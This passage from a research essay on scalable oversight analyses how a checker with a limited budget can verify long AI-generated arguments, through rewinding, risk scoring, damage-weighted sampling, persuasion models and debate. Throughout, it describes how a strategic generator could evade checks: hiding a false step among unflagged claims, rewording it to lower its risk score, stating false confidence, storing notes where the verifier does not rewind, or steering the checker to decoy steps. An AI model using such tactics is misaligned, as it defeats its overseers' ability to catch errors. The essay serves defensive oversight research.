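Chen and colleagues use cryptographic fingerprints and checksums to stop the generator from fitting its answers to the questions. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) instead relies on the verifier's control of the machine that runs the generator. The verifier saves the generator's state once it has settled all its answers, and asks for one of them. It then restores the saved state and asks for another. The generator answers each question with no record of the others, so it can do no better than if it had written down all its answers beforehand.

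For an ε-robust argument, the procedure accepts a false conclusion with probability at most 1/3 and needs about 1/ε human answers. Repeating the procedure lowers this probability. The guarantee holds even if the generator has unlimited computing power. It doesn't rely on cryptography, which Guan and colleagues consider an advantage now that AI-discovered results are putting cryptographic assumptions under scrutiny. The guarantee fails if the generator can store information somewhere that the verifier doesn't rewind. An AI agent that can write to a shared folder or send messages could leave itself notes about earlier questions, so the verifier would have to restore those systems too.

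Guan and colleagues tested the protocol on handwritten digits. They used a small classifier in place of a human judge. It predicts a digit from six visible pixels and is right for 59.4% of random selections. The computation runs the classifier on many six-pixel views of one image, records whether each output is, say, a 5, and takes the majority answer. As the number of views rose from 256 to 67 million, the median number of answers that the verifier checked stayed between 74 and 80. The chance of accepting a false result was below one in a trillion.

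This number follows almost directly from the formula. The median robustness was about 0.3, and if 31% of the answers in a list are wrong, the probability that roughly 76 draws all miss the wrong ones is about that small. Guan and colleagues also selected the 50 images because the majority was clear at the smallest size, and they note that for a plain majority the verifier could have sampled a similar number of views without a generator. The experiment does give some idea of the computing time. At the largest size, the verifier took about an eighth as long as a direct evaluation, and the generator took about 60 times as long. The measurements assume that saving and restoring the model takes no time, which wouldn't be true for a large language model.

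### Can real arguments have this much redundancy?

Ten checks of equally weighted answers give a 95% chance of catching a false conclusion only if at least 26% of the answers must be wrong for the conclusion to be false. Few arguments are written so that the conclusion would still hold with nearly that many wrong answers.

Chen and colleagues argue that arguments which rest on human judgement ought to be robust anyway, because people make mistakes and a conclusion that changes with a few of their answers doesn't mean much. If a person judges each claim correctly 98% of the time, the chance of getting all 200 claims in the chain right is under 2%. With the same accuracy, a reader of the 66 papers would misjudge one or two on average, far fewer than 17. This is a good reason to distrust long chains of vague judgements. It applies less to a mathematical derivation, where each step can be precise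 and a chain is the normal form of argument.

A few fragile points do little harm if the checker knows where they are. In the redundant example, claim A raises ρ only from 3.88 to 4.88, and each further claim that must be true would add 1. With five such claims and a budget of ten, the checker can check all five and spend the other five checks on the papers, which catches a false majority 79% of the time.

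Long chains are harder. Chen and colleagues suggest that redundancy could make many tasks robust, for instance by rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. This works well if the conclusion rests on one judgement, but in a chain it protects against human mistakes without making a lie easier to find. Suppose nine people answer for each of the 200 steps, and the majority decides each step. A generator with one false step has to misreport only five of the 1,800 answers, so ρ rises from 200 to 360.

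Separate derivations don't help either. If a conclusion stands when at least two of three independent 200-step chains hold, two false steps among the 600 can be enough to make it false, so the sensitivity is 300. Redundancy reduces the number of checks when each line of evidence is short. If each of the 66 papers in the majority vote stood for a chain of three claims, ρ would be about 11.6, which is still manageable. For a few checks to be enough, a long argument would therefore need many short pieces of evidence that each bear on the conclusion, instead of a long chain.

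Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that a generator could defend a large code change with reliable test coverage. Together, the tests would make it likely that the code works, even if no single test is convincing, so a reader would not have to follow every line. But tests support a slightly narrower conclusion, that the program behaves well in the situations they cover, and a strategic generator could put its error in one they don't.

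Some questions can't be given a redundant argument without changing the question. In the contract example of Chen and colleagues, every passage has to be correct. A rule that accepts a contract if most of its passages are sound would be easy to spot-check and might be good enough for a training score. But it would be useless to someone about to sign, because one bad clause can cause the loss.

The difficulty can also depend on the generator's answer. Guan and colleagues describe a model that reads hundreds of pages of company records and reports which laws the company broke. If the model reports a violation that one document proves, ρ = 1 and a single check is enough. If it reports no violation, that answer is correct only if none of the documents shows one, so ρ equals the number of documents.

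No one knows how often real oversight tasks fall on the easy side. Chen and colleagues list this as an open question, and Buhl and colleagues have to assume stability in their safety case. Goldwasser and Kalai, who study AI systems that keep working over many interactions, note that a robust final answer doesn't make the intermediate results robust, so a checker who relies on an intermediate result also needs to know how sensitive that result is.

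## Does checking the riskiest claims first work against a generator that knows the rule?

In the chain example, the structure of the argument gives no reason to check one claim before another. Some claims may still be more likely to be wrong than others, so a checker with ten checks can use risk scores to rank the claims and check the riskiest first.

### How a claim gets a risk score

The signal that takes the least compute to get is a model's own uncertainty. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) trains a model to break a long answer into single claims and give each a confidence between 0 and 1. Software can also read uncertainty from the probabilities a model gives to its possible next words. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) measures how much more probability a model gives to one verdict on a claim than to the other. It also measures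 how far the model's arguments from opposing assumptions contradict each other. A claim that does badly on both measures gets a deep search for evidence, and one that does badly on only one gets a narrower search. A simpler method is to ask the model the same question several times and treat a claim as risky if the answers differ.

These signals are better at ranking claims than at estimating how many are wrong. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) compared models' reported confidence with their accuracy. More confident answers were generally more accurate, but on a set of questions with images, all eight models were overconfident on average, one of them by 59.6 percentage points. A ranking can still be useful despite some overconfidence, since only the order matters. But a checker who reads only the low-confidence answers will miss any errors in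 the high-confidence ones.

A second model can also read the argument and score each step. *FaithSieve* (2026) does this for mathematical proofs, because producing a Lean check for every small step would take too many resources. A model gives each step a suspicion score between 0 and 1, and Lean then examines the earliest step that scores above 0.6, along with a few steps before it. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) instructs its model to report an error if the proof would break without the step and a competent reader could not fill the gap by standard methods. The first condition concerns how much an error would matter, which is the more reliable guide, as discussed later.

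Such verifiers also raise false alarms. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) tested an AI agent on 21 proofs that experts had already judged, and the agent failed to verify three of the valid ones. Experts leave out assumptions that everyone in their field shares, and a strict reader can mistake the omission for a gap.

A missing source is an obvious warning sign in a research report, but the claim may be true and its reference lost along the way. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) examined three systems in which several AI agents search the web and write a report with citations. They tested each agent's output against the material it had received and found that the coordinating agent's mistakes mostly concerned citations. A weak claim can also look well supported. According to *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*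 (2026), errors often arise when an agent keeps reusing a poorly supported claim as evidence for later ones.

### The gain when errors are honest

If errors do not react to the selection rule, checking the riskiest claims first is the right thing to do. Mirrokni, Kiyani and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Edit Discovery in Human–AI Interactions* for a stream of AI answers that a costly reviewer can confirm or correct. Let η be the probability that an answer needs correcting and c the cost of reviewing it. The best policy reviews the answer when

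η > α + βc,

where α and β depend on the budget and on how many wasted reviews are acceptable. If all reviews cost the same, the reviewer simply starts with the answers most likely to be wrong.

Nobody knows η exactly, so Mirrokni and colleagues estimate it with a small model that learns from each review. They tested the method on four sets of reasoning and factual questions. In each of 250 rounds, the reviewer received ten answers from a much larger model and could check up to five. On all four sets, using the learned score left fewer errors among the unreviewed answers than using random scores or letting the larger model choose which answers to review.

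dela Cruz, Hendrickx and Larson (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Confidence-based Check Set Selection*, used a model's stated confidence directly. Four language models sorted tweets from 16 disasters for relief workers, and then estimated how likely each of their labels was to be correct. A person would review the 20% with the lowest estimates. This beat a random 20% in 63 of the 64 combinations of model and disaster, but the gain varied a great deal. For GPT-4o and an earthquake in Pakistan, review raised accuracy from 66% to 87%, where a random sample would have reached about 73%. For GPT-4o mini and an earthquake in California, it raised accuracy from 74% to 80%, and a random sample would have reached 79%. These figures assume that the person corrects every wrong label. The models date from 2024, so newer ones may rank their own errors differently.

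Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, built a test with 720 answers, half of them deliberately wrong, and a budget of 144 reviews. Random selection left 80% of the wrong answers unread. Ranking by stated confidence left 79%, but a score that compared each answer with its source left only 60.5%. The lowest possible figure is 60%, because 144 reviews can cover at most 144 of the 360 wrong answers.

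Park and colleagues argue that a reviewer should also consider what a review can achieve. They multiplied each answer's risk by how easily the evidence would allow a correction and by how serious the error would be. Ranking answers by this product found about as many wrong ones as ranking by risk alone, but the available evidence was enough to correct about 102 of them, compared with 43 for the risk ranking. This matters to someone who has to correct answers before users see them, but less to a checker who has to accept or reject a whole argument, since one error is enough for a rejection, whether or not it can be corrected.

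In the chain example, suppose a risk score flags 20 of the 200 claims, and an honest generator's only error is among them 80% of the time. A checker who draws ten of the 20 flagged claims at random finds the error with probability 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, compared with 5% for the plain lottery over all 200.

### The loss when the generator places the error

A strategic generator puts its false claim among the 180 that aren't flagged, so the checker never finds it. The generator doesn't need to predict which of the 20 flagged claims the checker will draw. The soundness limit therefore rises from 0.95 under the lottery to 1, which is no guarantee.

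If the generator can run the scoring software, it can reword a false step until its risk score falls below the cutoff for checking. Scores that depend on stated confidence are even easier to defeat, because the generator can state high confidence in a false claim. It can also attach a real but irrelevant source to a claim that would otherwise lack one. Repeated questioning is harder to manipulate if the checker questions a different model, but two models that share a misconception will agree on the wrong answer.

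Training can have the same effect. If a risk score determines which answers are checked, training penalises only the errors that score highly. Over time, the remaining errors will tend to be ones that the score misses.

The test by Park and colleagues has a gap of this kind. Their combined ranking selected for review 93% of the answers with a wrong number, but none of the 60 answers that overstated the scope of a finding, because those errors were hard to correct from the evidence. Park and colleagues created the errors themselves and did not design the ranking to resist an opponent, but a generator that knew the ranking and budget could overstate the scope of its findings with no risk of being checked.

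A score trained only on the claims it selects may never reveal such a gap. Mirrokni and colleagues also prove that, for any sequence of answers, including one that changes over time, their method stays within the budget and keeps the average share of reviews that go to correct answers close to a chosen limit. But this result doesn't limit the errors in unreviewed answers, which the method never observes. A checker in the chain example could read the flagged claims in a thousand arguments, find nothing wrong, and still learn nothing about the other 180 claims in each.

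Choi and colleagues avoid this problem by using confidence only to divide answers into groups. The checker draws at random from every group and weights the results by group size, so the estimate of overall accuracy is unbiased even if the confidence figures are misleading. With 200 checks allocated in proportion to group size, the typical error in estimating GPT-5.5's accuracy on a large set of exam questions was about 2.5 percentage points, which is precise enough to compare two models. But a single false claim among 200 changes the share of true claims by only half a point, so the method can't distinguish a sound chain argument from one that fails because of a single false claim.

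Some information about risk remains useful even when the generator knows the rule. If Lean has verified 150 of the 200 steps, and someone has confirmed that the formal statements match the intended ones, the generator cannot hide an error in those steps. Ten random checks of the remaining 50 then find a single error 20% of the time. The Lean check rules out places where an error could be, whereas a risk score only predicts where the error is, and the generator can make that prediction wrong by putting the error in a step with a low score.

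### Weighting claims by damage

Some undetected errors do more damage than others. In a contract, for example, a false statement about who owns a patent may do more damage than one about a delivery date. Let v_i be the damage if claim i is false and the checker misses it, and let p_i be the probability that the checker verifies claim i. These probabilities add up to the budget k. If the generator makes one error and places it in claim i, the expected damage is v_i(1 − p_i). A generator that knows the probabilities will choose the claim where this product is largest, so the checker should set them to make the largest product as small as possible.

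To find the best probabilities, the checker can start from a target L for the worst expected damage:

1. If v_i is at most L, claim i needs no checks, because even a certain miss costs no more than L.
2. If v_i is above L, the condition v_i(1 − p_i) ≤ L requires p_i to be at least 1 − L/v_i.
3. The lowest achievable L is the one at which these minimum probabilities add up to exactly k.

If 20 of the 200 claims in the chain example have v = 1 and the other 180 have v = 0.5, then with L = 0.5 each of the 20 major claims must be checked with probability 1 − 0.5/1, or one half, and the minor claims need no checks. This uses the full budget of 20 × 0.5 = 10 checks. The checker therefore picks ten of the 20 major claims at random and leaves the minor ones unchecked. No rule with ten checks can do better, because a lower L would require checking each major claim with a probability above one half.

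| Rule | Chance of checking a major claim | Chance of checking a minor claim | Worst expected damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 checks, equal chances | 5% | 5% | 0.95 |
| 10 checks, chances proportional to damage | 9.1% | 4.5% | 0.91 |
| 10 checks, best rule | 50% | 0% | 0.50 |
| 20 checks, best rule | 52.6% | 5.3% | 0.47 |

Checking claims in proportion to the damage they could do achieves little here, because it uses most of the budget on minor claims that the generator would not choose anyway. *Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response* (2026) gives an example of the same weakness in a different setting, where an auditor publishes noisy statistics about an AI system and the developer reacts to them. In that example, dividing the auditor's attention in proportion to harm is not the best choice.

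In the last row of the table, doubling the budget lowers the worst expected damage only from 0.50 to 0.47. Once it has fallen to 0.50, the generator can do as much expected damage with an unread minor claim as with a major one, so any further reduction requires spreading the extra checking over all 200 claims.

Das and colleagues arrive at nearly the same formula for auditing people who may misreport their circumstances to an agency. They set a limit u on what a lie may be worth and don't audit reports that pay less than u. They audit each of the others with probability (payment − u)/penalty, with small adjustments to break ties, so that lying is worth about u whichever of these reports the applicant chooses. If the penalty equals the payment, the probability is 1 − u/payment, which is the formula in step 2 with u in place of L.

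The rule also tolerates mistakes in the damage estimates. If no claim's real damage is more than twice its estimate, the worst expected damage is at most twice the calculated L. The harm from a mistaken risk score has no such limit, because an error in a claim the checker skips as safe causes its full damage every time. Weighting by damage therefore limits expected damage even when the generator knows the rule, while weighting by where errors seem likely may not if the generator can foresee the checker's guess.

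Whether this works depends on who estimates the damage. A generator that supplies the estimates can describe its false claim as a minor detail, and one that writes the argument can move a decisive assumption into a footnote. The checker needs to work out v_i from the claim's role in the argument, as with the weights in the redundant example.

The rule has a more serious weakness if the generator can make several errors and their damage adds up. In the worked case, the generator could falsify all 180 minor claims, which the checker never reads, and cause total damage of 90. Ten checks spread evenly over the 200 claims would keep the expected total below 7 whatever the generator did, because many errors are easy to find and a single discovery leads to rejection. Leaving many minor clauses unread is therefore dangerous in a contract, where each bad clause may cost money separately. The best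 odds of checking each claim can also be hard to compute. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026), which studies a firm deciding which features of an application to audit, shows that allocating the audits is computationally intractable in general when the ways of cheating overlap and inspections are limited.

The rule limits expected damage, not the chance of accepting a false conclusion. In the worked case, the checker always accepts an argument whose only error is in a minor claim, so the soundness limit is 1. If every false conclusion is equally bad, all the v_i are equal and the best rule is again the plain lottery.

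### Announcing the odds

The calculation above assumes that the generator knows every p_i, so publishing the odds does not weaken the rule. Game theorists have long studied such problems as *inspection games*, in which an inspector with limited resources faces someone who may break a rule. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) explains why neither side can settle on a fixed choice. If the inspector always comes, the other party obeys and the visits are wasted, but if the inspector then stays away, the other party gains by breaking the rule again. In the only equilibrium, both sides act at random, with some inspections and some violations.

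*Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) generalises Melvin Dresher's game in which an inspector spreads a few visits over a larger number of periods. The other party breaks the rule at most once, and can count the visits. If both sides prefer legal action to a detected violation, the inspector gains by announcing the odds of a visit and committing to them. Those odds can make obeying the rule the other party's better choice, so the inspector doesn't have to wait to catch a violation.

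A generator that delivers a contract in instalments could count the checks already used in the same way. If the checker has used all ten checks by clause 120, the generator can put an error anywhere in the last 80 clauses without risk of a check finding it. This is another reason to draw the clauses to check only once the text is complete.

### Auditors, tax offices and workplace inspectors

Financial auditors usually concentrate on large amounts, which resembles weighting by damage, and on accounts that look risky. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of US public companies, also expects their testing to be hard to predict. PCAOB's *Auditing Standard No. 13* directs auditors to vary their procedures from year to year. One of its examples is testing accounts the auditor would otherwise skip because of their size or assessed risk. PCAOB's *Fraud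 Risk Resources* lists this unpredictability among the required responses to the risk of fraud.

The requirement addresses both weaknesses described above. A company that knows how its auditor assesses risk could hide fraud in accounts that look safe, and many small false entries can add up to a large misstatement. But the requirement specifies only an "element" of unpredictability, with no minimum chance of checking each account, so nobody can calculate how likely the auditor is to miss a given fraud.

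*Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2025) reports a field comparison in Senegal, where tax inspectors chose half of one year's audits and a transparent risk-scoring algorithm chose the other half. The algorithm's audits detected 89% less evasion, and inspectors were 18 percentage points less likely to carry them out. Bachas and colleagues attribute the result to the inspectors' expertise, the complexity of the task and the limits of the data. The result shows that a risk score can select audits poorly even before anyone tries to defeat it, but it doesn't show how firms behave once they know the formula.

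An earlier paper on the Senegalese programme, *How To Target Enforcement* (2021), describes how cases were selected for desk audits, which inspectors carry out from the office. Inspectors chose 45% of the cases, a risk-scoring algorithm selected another 45%, and the last 10% were random. The random cases can reveal evasion among firms that neither the inspectors nor the algorithm would have picked.

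Other work on targeting now predicts what an inspection would achieve rather than who breaks the rules. In *Optimal Audit Targeting with Machine Learning*, Lacoste and Farooq (2025) rank taxpayers in Pakistan by the revenue an audit would recover immediately, its effect on tax payments in later years, and its cost.

In *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) compared targeting US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) inspections by predicted injuries with targeting them by the predicted effect of an inspection. OSHA had assigned some inspections at random, which let the researchers measure their effect. On average, an inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over the next five years, a fall of 9%. Johnson and colleagues estimate that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces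 where a visit would help most. Choosing the workplaces with the most expected injuries would have done nearly as well.

Risk scores can work well for choosing OSHA inspections because nobody plans where accidents happen to avoid an inspector. But employers can more easily influence the records behind the scores. If they knew that reported injuries led to inspections, some might report fewer, and an estimate based on past inspections would not account for this. OSHA would need to keep some inspections random to detect the change.

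## Can the generator's own message guide the checker to the right claim?

A generator may have information about its argument that no risk score picks up. Its message could identify which steps are routine and which ones the conclusion depends on. This could save the checker a lot of reading if the generator is honest, but a dishonest generator could use the same kind of message to lead the checker away from a false claim. Economists study a simpler version of this problem, in which a *speaker* knows all the facts and a *listener* can verify only one of them.

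### Two facts and one check

*On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2004) describes an applicant who has held two similar jobs. The employer wants to hire him if his average performance was good enough, but has time to call only one of his former employers. The applicant wants the job whatever the facts are, and he can say anything. Before hearing him, the employer commits to a rule for which former employer to call after each possible message and which answers lead to an offer. The best rule minimizes the probability of a wrong decision, given that the applicant says whatever most improves his chances.

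Suppose an applicant's performance in each of two jobs is a score between 0 and 1, all pairs of scores are equally likely, and the employer wants to hire him if the scores add up to at least 1. An employer who ignores the applicant's message can do no better than check one job and hire him if that score is at least 1/2, which is wrong a quarter of the time. If the employer instead lets the applicant choose which job to check and hires him if that score is at least 2/3, the error rate falls to 1/6. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that no rule does better. The choice helps because the applicant picks the job with his higher score, and a high score there makes a high total likely.

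The employer could also ask for both scores, toss a coin to decide which one to check, and hire if the claimed total is at least 1 and the checked score matches the claim. On average this rule is wrong a quarter of the time, because an unqualified applicant can tell the truth about one job, exaggerate the other and pass half the time. No unqualified applicant can pass more often than that, so the rule has a soundness limit of 0.5. The rule with the lower average error has a limit of 1, because it always hires an applicant with scores of 0.7 and 0.

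Random checking can also lower the average error when one fact means little without the other. A lawyer tells a judge that two witnesses contradict each other, and the judge can question only one of them. If each testimony can take ten equally likely values, the witnesses agree in ten of the 100 combinations. A judge who asks the lawyer for both testimonies and checks one at random makes five mistakes on average over the 100 combinations, while the best rule without randomness makes nine. In the applicant's case, random checking doesn't lower the average error, because a higher score always counts in his favour and mixing the scores of two unqualified applicants never produces a qualified one.

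Glazer and Rubinstein also prove a limit on every such rule. Suppose one applicant did well in both jobs, another only in the first and a third only in the second, and only the one who did well in both deserves the offer. The probabilities of a wrong decision about these three add up to at least 1, because both weaker applicants can repeat what the strong one says word for word. Whichever job the employer then checks, one of them looks exactly like the strong applicant. An employer who always hires the strong applicant must therefore hire at least one of the weaker ones half the time or more.

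### When one check reveals everything

In some settings a single check is enough to learn everything the speaker knows. Carroll and Egorov (2019), in *Strategic Communication with Minimal Verification*, consider a firm that can test a programmer's mathematics or coding, but not both. The candidate has skill x in mathematics and y in coding, and wants the firm's estimate of x + y to be as high as possible. The procedure has three steps:

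1. The candidate reports p = x/(x + y), the share of his total skill that is mathematical.
2. The firm tests mathematics with probability p and coding with probability 1 − p.
3. From the skill it has measured and the reported share, the firm calculates the other skill.

Suppose the candidate's mathematics skill is x = 0.6 and his coding skill is y = 0.3, so the true share of mathematics is 2/3. If he reports 1/2 instead, the firm will estimate his total skill as 1.2 after a mathematics test and 0.6 after a coding test. Each test is equally likely, so the average estimate is 0.9, his true total. Other false reports give the same average or a lower one, so he can't gain by lying. The firm doesn't need to know how skills are distributed among candidates, and it has no reason to depart from the announced probabilities. But it does need an accurate test. If the reported share is 0.1 and the mathematics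 test is off by 0.05, the estimate of coding skill is off by 0.45.

Carroll and Egorov work out exactly when such a procedure exists. Let V(x, y) be the speaker's payoff when the listener believes that the facts are x and y, with V(0, 0) = 0. With two facts, full learning is possible if and only if

V(x, y) ≤ V(x, 0) + V(0, y) for all x and y.

Full learning requires that having both skills be worth no more than the sum of what each is worth alone. An argument in which every claim must be true fails this condition, since one true claim without the other is worth nothing. The firm would have to test mathematics every time to deter a candidate who can only code from claiming both skills, and test coding every time to deter one who knows only mathematics. With more than two facts, full learning is also impossible whenever all the facts together are worth more than the sum of what each is worth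 alone. One sound paper does not make a majority, so this rules out full learning for a majority vote with an accept-or-reject decision.

The condition does hold when the generator's reward adds up over claims, as a training score might. Suppose a report contains 200 claims, of which 150 are true, and the generator marks the ones it asserts are true. The checker then checks one marked claim at random. If that claim is true, the generator earns a point for every marked claim, and if it is false, the generator earns nothing. Marking only the 150 true claims earns 150 points for certain. Marking all 200 earns 200 points with probability 3/4, which also averages 150. One check removes the expected gain from lying, although only a risk-averse generator would strictly prefer to be honest. The check deters lying but does not guarantee soundness, and it depends on the generator being able to tell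 which of its claims are true.

### Naming the strongest claims

*Checking Cheap Talk* (Ball and Gao, 2025) drops the assumption that the listener can commit to a rule. A seller knows which of a product's N attributes are good. The buyer sees the seller's message, checks one attribute and decides whether to buy at a fixed price. In what Ball and Gao call a top-k equilibrium, the seller names the k best attributes without ranking them, breaking ties at random. The buyer checks one of the k at random and buys if it is good. A product with j good attributes then sells with probability min(j, k)/k.

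The buyer must have reason to follow the seller's suggestion, and this depends on the price. In Ball and Gao's numerical example there are four attributes, the number of good ones is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 4, and the product is worth that number to the buyer. Their formulas give the following values:

| Attributes the seller names | Chance of a sale | Highest price at which the buyer checks a named attribute and buys if it is good |
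|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 1.67 |
| 2 | 70% | 2.00 |
| 3 | 60% | 2.33 |
| None (buyer checks at random) | 50% | 3.00 |

At a price of 2, naming two attributes raises the chance of a sale from 50% to 70%, but the buyer's expected gain stays at 0.5. At a price of 1.5, the buyer's expected gain rises from 0.75 to 0.80 if the seller names its single best attribute. So the seller's advice can be worth following and still help the seller much more than the buyer.

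This kind of advice is useless in the chain example. A generator with one false claim among 200 can name up to 199 claims and leave out the false one. Checks limited to the named claims then never find it, and the soundness limit rises to 1.

No other use of the message would do better than the lottery. Ball and Gao prove that in any equilibrium, a product with j − 1 good attributes sells at least (j − 1)/j times as often as one with j. The proof again relies on imitation, because a generator with one false claim can copy whatever an honest generator would write in support of a true conclusion. For ten checks on the chain example, the same reasoning gives the same limit of 0.95 that follows from Li and colleagues' lower bound.

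### Messages that commit the generator to specifics

A message can still help when the conclusion doesn't need every claim to be true. In another of Glazer and Rubinstein's examples, there are three yes-or-no facts, with all eight combinations equally likely, and the listener should accept if at least two facts are true. A listener who ignores the speaker and checks one fact is wrong 25% of the time. If the speaker must name two facts as true and the listener checks one of them at random, the error falls to about 19%. The message helps because the speaker no longer relies on the third fact, so any lie must be about one of the two facts the listener might check.

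The list of papers in the redundant example has the same effect. Suppose we ignore claim A and the generator states only that 66 of the 99 papers are sound, without naming them. The checker would expect to find some unsound papers even if this were true, so finding one would not justify rejection. A checker who makes ten independent draws and accepts if at least six papers are sound would accept about 79% of the time when 66 are sound, and about 36% of the time when only 49 are.

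Once the generator names the 66 papers, the checker can reject the argument if it finds even one of them unsound. A checker that draws ten papers from the list always accepts an honest argument and accepts a false conclusion about 5% of the time. The generator's message improves both rates because the checker now knows which papers must be sound, though it still draws them at random.

### People who choose what to show and what to check

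In *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information*, Burdea, Montero and Sefton (2023) turned Glazer and Rubinstein's model into a card game for 540 students at the University of Nottingham. A sender saw two cards with values from 1 to 9 and told a receiver what they were, truthfully or not. The hand was good if the cards added up to at least 11 in half of the sessions, or at least 9 in the other half. Senders earned a point whenever the receiver accepted the hand. Receivers earned a point for accepting a good hand or rejecting a bad one. Some receivers had only the sender's report, others chose one card to look at, and a third group saw one card that the sender chose. Everyone played 30 rounds, with new pairs each round.

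| Total needed for a good hand | Correct decisions, no card seen | Receiver chooses the card | Sender chooses the card |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 52% | 78% | 77% |
| 9 | 64% | 87% | 83% |

Seeing a card helped a great deal, but the differences between the last two columns are not statistically significant. Still, the players behaved quite differently in the two versions. In the games with a threshold of 11, senders who claimed a good hand showed the higher card 96% of the time. Receivers who could choose acted more like auditors trying to catch a lie, and checked the higher of the two claims only 65% of the time. They found a false claim in 30% of cases, versus less than 4% when the sender chose.

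The two groups of receivers also made different mistakes. Receivers accepted 68% of the bad hands that contained a 7 or higher when the sender chose, compared with 44% when the receiver chose. For bad hands without such a card, they accepted 14% when the sender chose and 23% when the receiver chose. These differences roughly cancelled out on average, but a strategic generator would exploit whichever weakness its checker had.

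Burdea and colleagues also calculated how well various rules would have worked against what senders actually did in the version where the receiver chose. Checking a card at random, and accepting if the sender claimed a good hand and the card matched the claim, would have been right 79% of the time. Checking the card with the higher claim instead, and also requiring it to be at least 7, would have been right 85% of the time, almost as often as the best possible response. But a sender with a 7 and a 1 could claim a 7 and a 4 and always get past the second rule, while the random check would catch that lie half the time.

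Confirming the strongest claim can mislead a receiver who thinks too little about the sender's motives. Burdea, Montero and Sefton (2020), in an earlier version of the paper, consider senders who exaggerate only as much as they must. If such a sender claims a 7 and a 4, and the 7 is real, the second card is equally likely to be a 4, 3, 2 or 1. The receiver should still reject after confirming the 7, because three of the four possible hands are bad.

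Burdea and colleagues warn that letting the sender choose may do more harm when messages and evidence are more complex. Long arguments are such a case. In the card game, a high card makes a high total likely, so the sender's best evidence gives information about the whole hand, whereas the correctness of the easiest step in a derivation gives none about the hardest step.

### Asking a generator where to look

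The economic models also assume that both sides know in advance which facts are at issue. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) makes the same assumption for AI agents that justify their proposed actions to a validator. The validator picks claims to check at random from a fixed list of claim types. A fixed list is realistic for a routine request with standard fields, but a new proof or a long contract has no such list unless someone other than the generator writes one.

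The speaker in these models knows every fact exactly. A real generator may have made an honest mistake that it hasn't located, so its advice on what to check is only as reliable as its ability to judge its own work. It can't deliberately steer the checker away from that mistake, but it may do so by accident if it recommends ten other claims.

A summary that lists the "key steps" of an argument can lead the checker to verify those steps and trust the rest. People seem prone to this kind of trust. Farina and Leccese (2025) note in *Hiding a Flaw?* that earlier disclosure experiments found that senders often withhold unfavourable information and receivers stay too optimistic about what they haven't seen. A checker who confirms ten recommended steps in the chain example may become more confident in the other 190, even though a strategic generator could have chosen the ten to produce that confidence.

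Asking the generator for its weakest claims fails if it is rewarded for acceptance whether or not its argument is correct. Ball and Gao explain why using a seller who always wants the buyer to accept. If the buyer believed that the seller was pointing to one of the worst attributes, the seller would do best to point to one of the best, because the buyer would be even more impressed to find it good. A generator could likewise present a correct but difficult-looking step as its main source of doubt, and get credit for candour when the checker finds the step correct. The generator has no incentive to name the false claim, but an opponent rewarded for rejection does.

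## What does an opposing debater add by choosing the claim to check?

In the chain example, a checker who draws claims at random needs 190 checks for a 95% chance of finding the one false claim. An opponent that knows which claim is false can name it, so one check is enough.

### Cross-examination

The simplest protocol built on this idea is *cross-examination*. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, describe it in three steps:

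1. The generator writes out every step of its argument.
2. The opponent names one step as wrong and lists the earlier steps that it depends on.
3. The checker reads only these steps. If the named step follows from the others, the checker accepts the conclusion, and otherwise rejects it.

If the conclusion of a chain argument is false, the argument contains a first false claim. That claim can't follow from the claims before it, which are all true, so an opponent that names it wins. If the conclusion is true and the generator has made no mistakes, the opponent loses whichever claim it names. A single check gives a soundness limit of 0, compared with 0.95 for ten random checks, as long as the opponent can find the false claim and the checker judges it correctly. The checker needs only one honest debater and doesn't have to know which one it is.

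The lower limit on checks that Li and colleagues proved doesn't apply here, because this opponent already knows which claim is false.

Splitting the true steps into smaller ones no longer helps the generator, because the opponent can still point to the error and the checker still judges only one step. The opponent can also object that a step needs an assumption the generator never stated, which a random check of the listed claims would miss.

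Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano introduced cross-examination in 2020 as a way to question several copies of a debater that can't communicate with each other. A developer can get the same effect by running the model again without the earlier messages. Like rewinding, this stops the model from adjusting one answer to match another.

Under cross-examination, an honest generator can lose because of one small mistake. In the redundant example, suppose the conclusion is true but the generator has a 1% chance of misjudging each of the 66 papers. It will make at least one mistake about 48% of the time, and an opponent that finds the mistake wins, even though the majority never depended on that paper.

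One more turn largely fixes this. The opponent must either name claim A or list 17 of the 66 papers that it considers unsound. If it lists papers, the generator picks one of them to defend, and the checker reads only that paper. If fewer than 50 papers are sound, the opponent can list 17 unsound ones, and the generator has no sound paper to defend. If at least 50 are sound, every list of 17 contains a sound one. An honest generator that has misjudged one paper and picks at random from the list loses at most one time in 17.

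### Debate and PSPACE

Extra turns let a weak judge settle harder questions, and *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) works out how much harder. It replaces the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, and gives the debaters unlimited computing power.

Working alone, such a judge can answer the questions in the class P. If a single system proposes a solution for the judge to check, the class grows to NP. With an opponent, the answer is yes if there is a move by the generator such that, for every reply by the opponent, the judge accepts. Each further turn adds another "there is a move" or "for every reply" to this condition. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the question's length, debate covers all of PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve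 with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The proof is short because complexity theorists already knew how to write every PSPACE problem as a game of this form.

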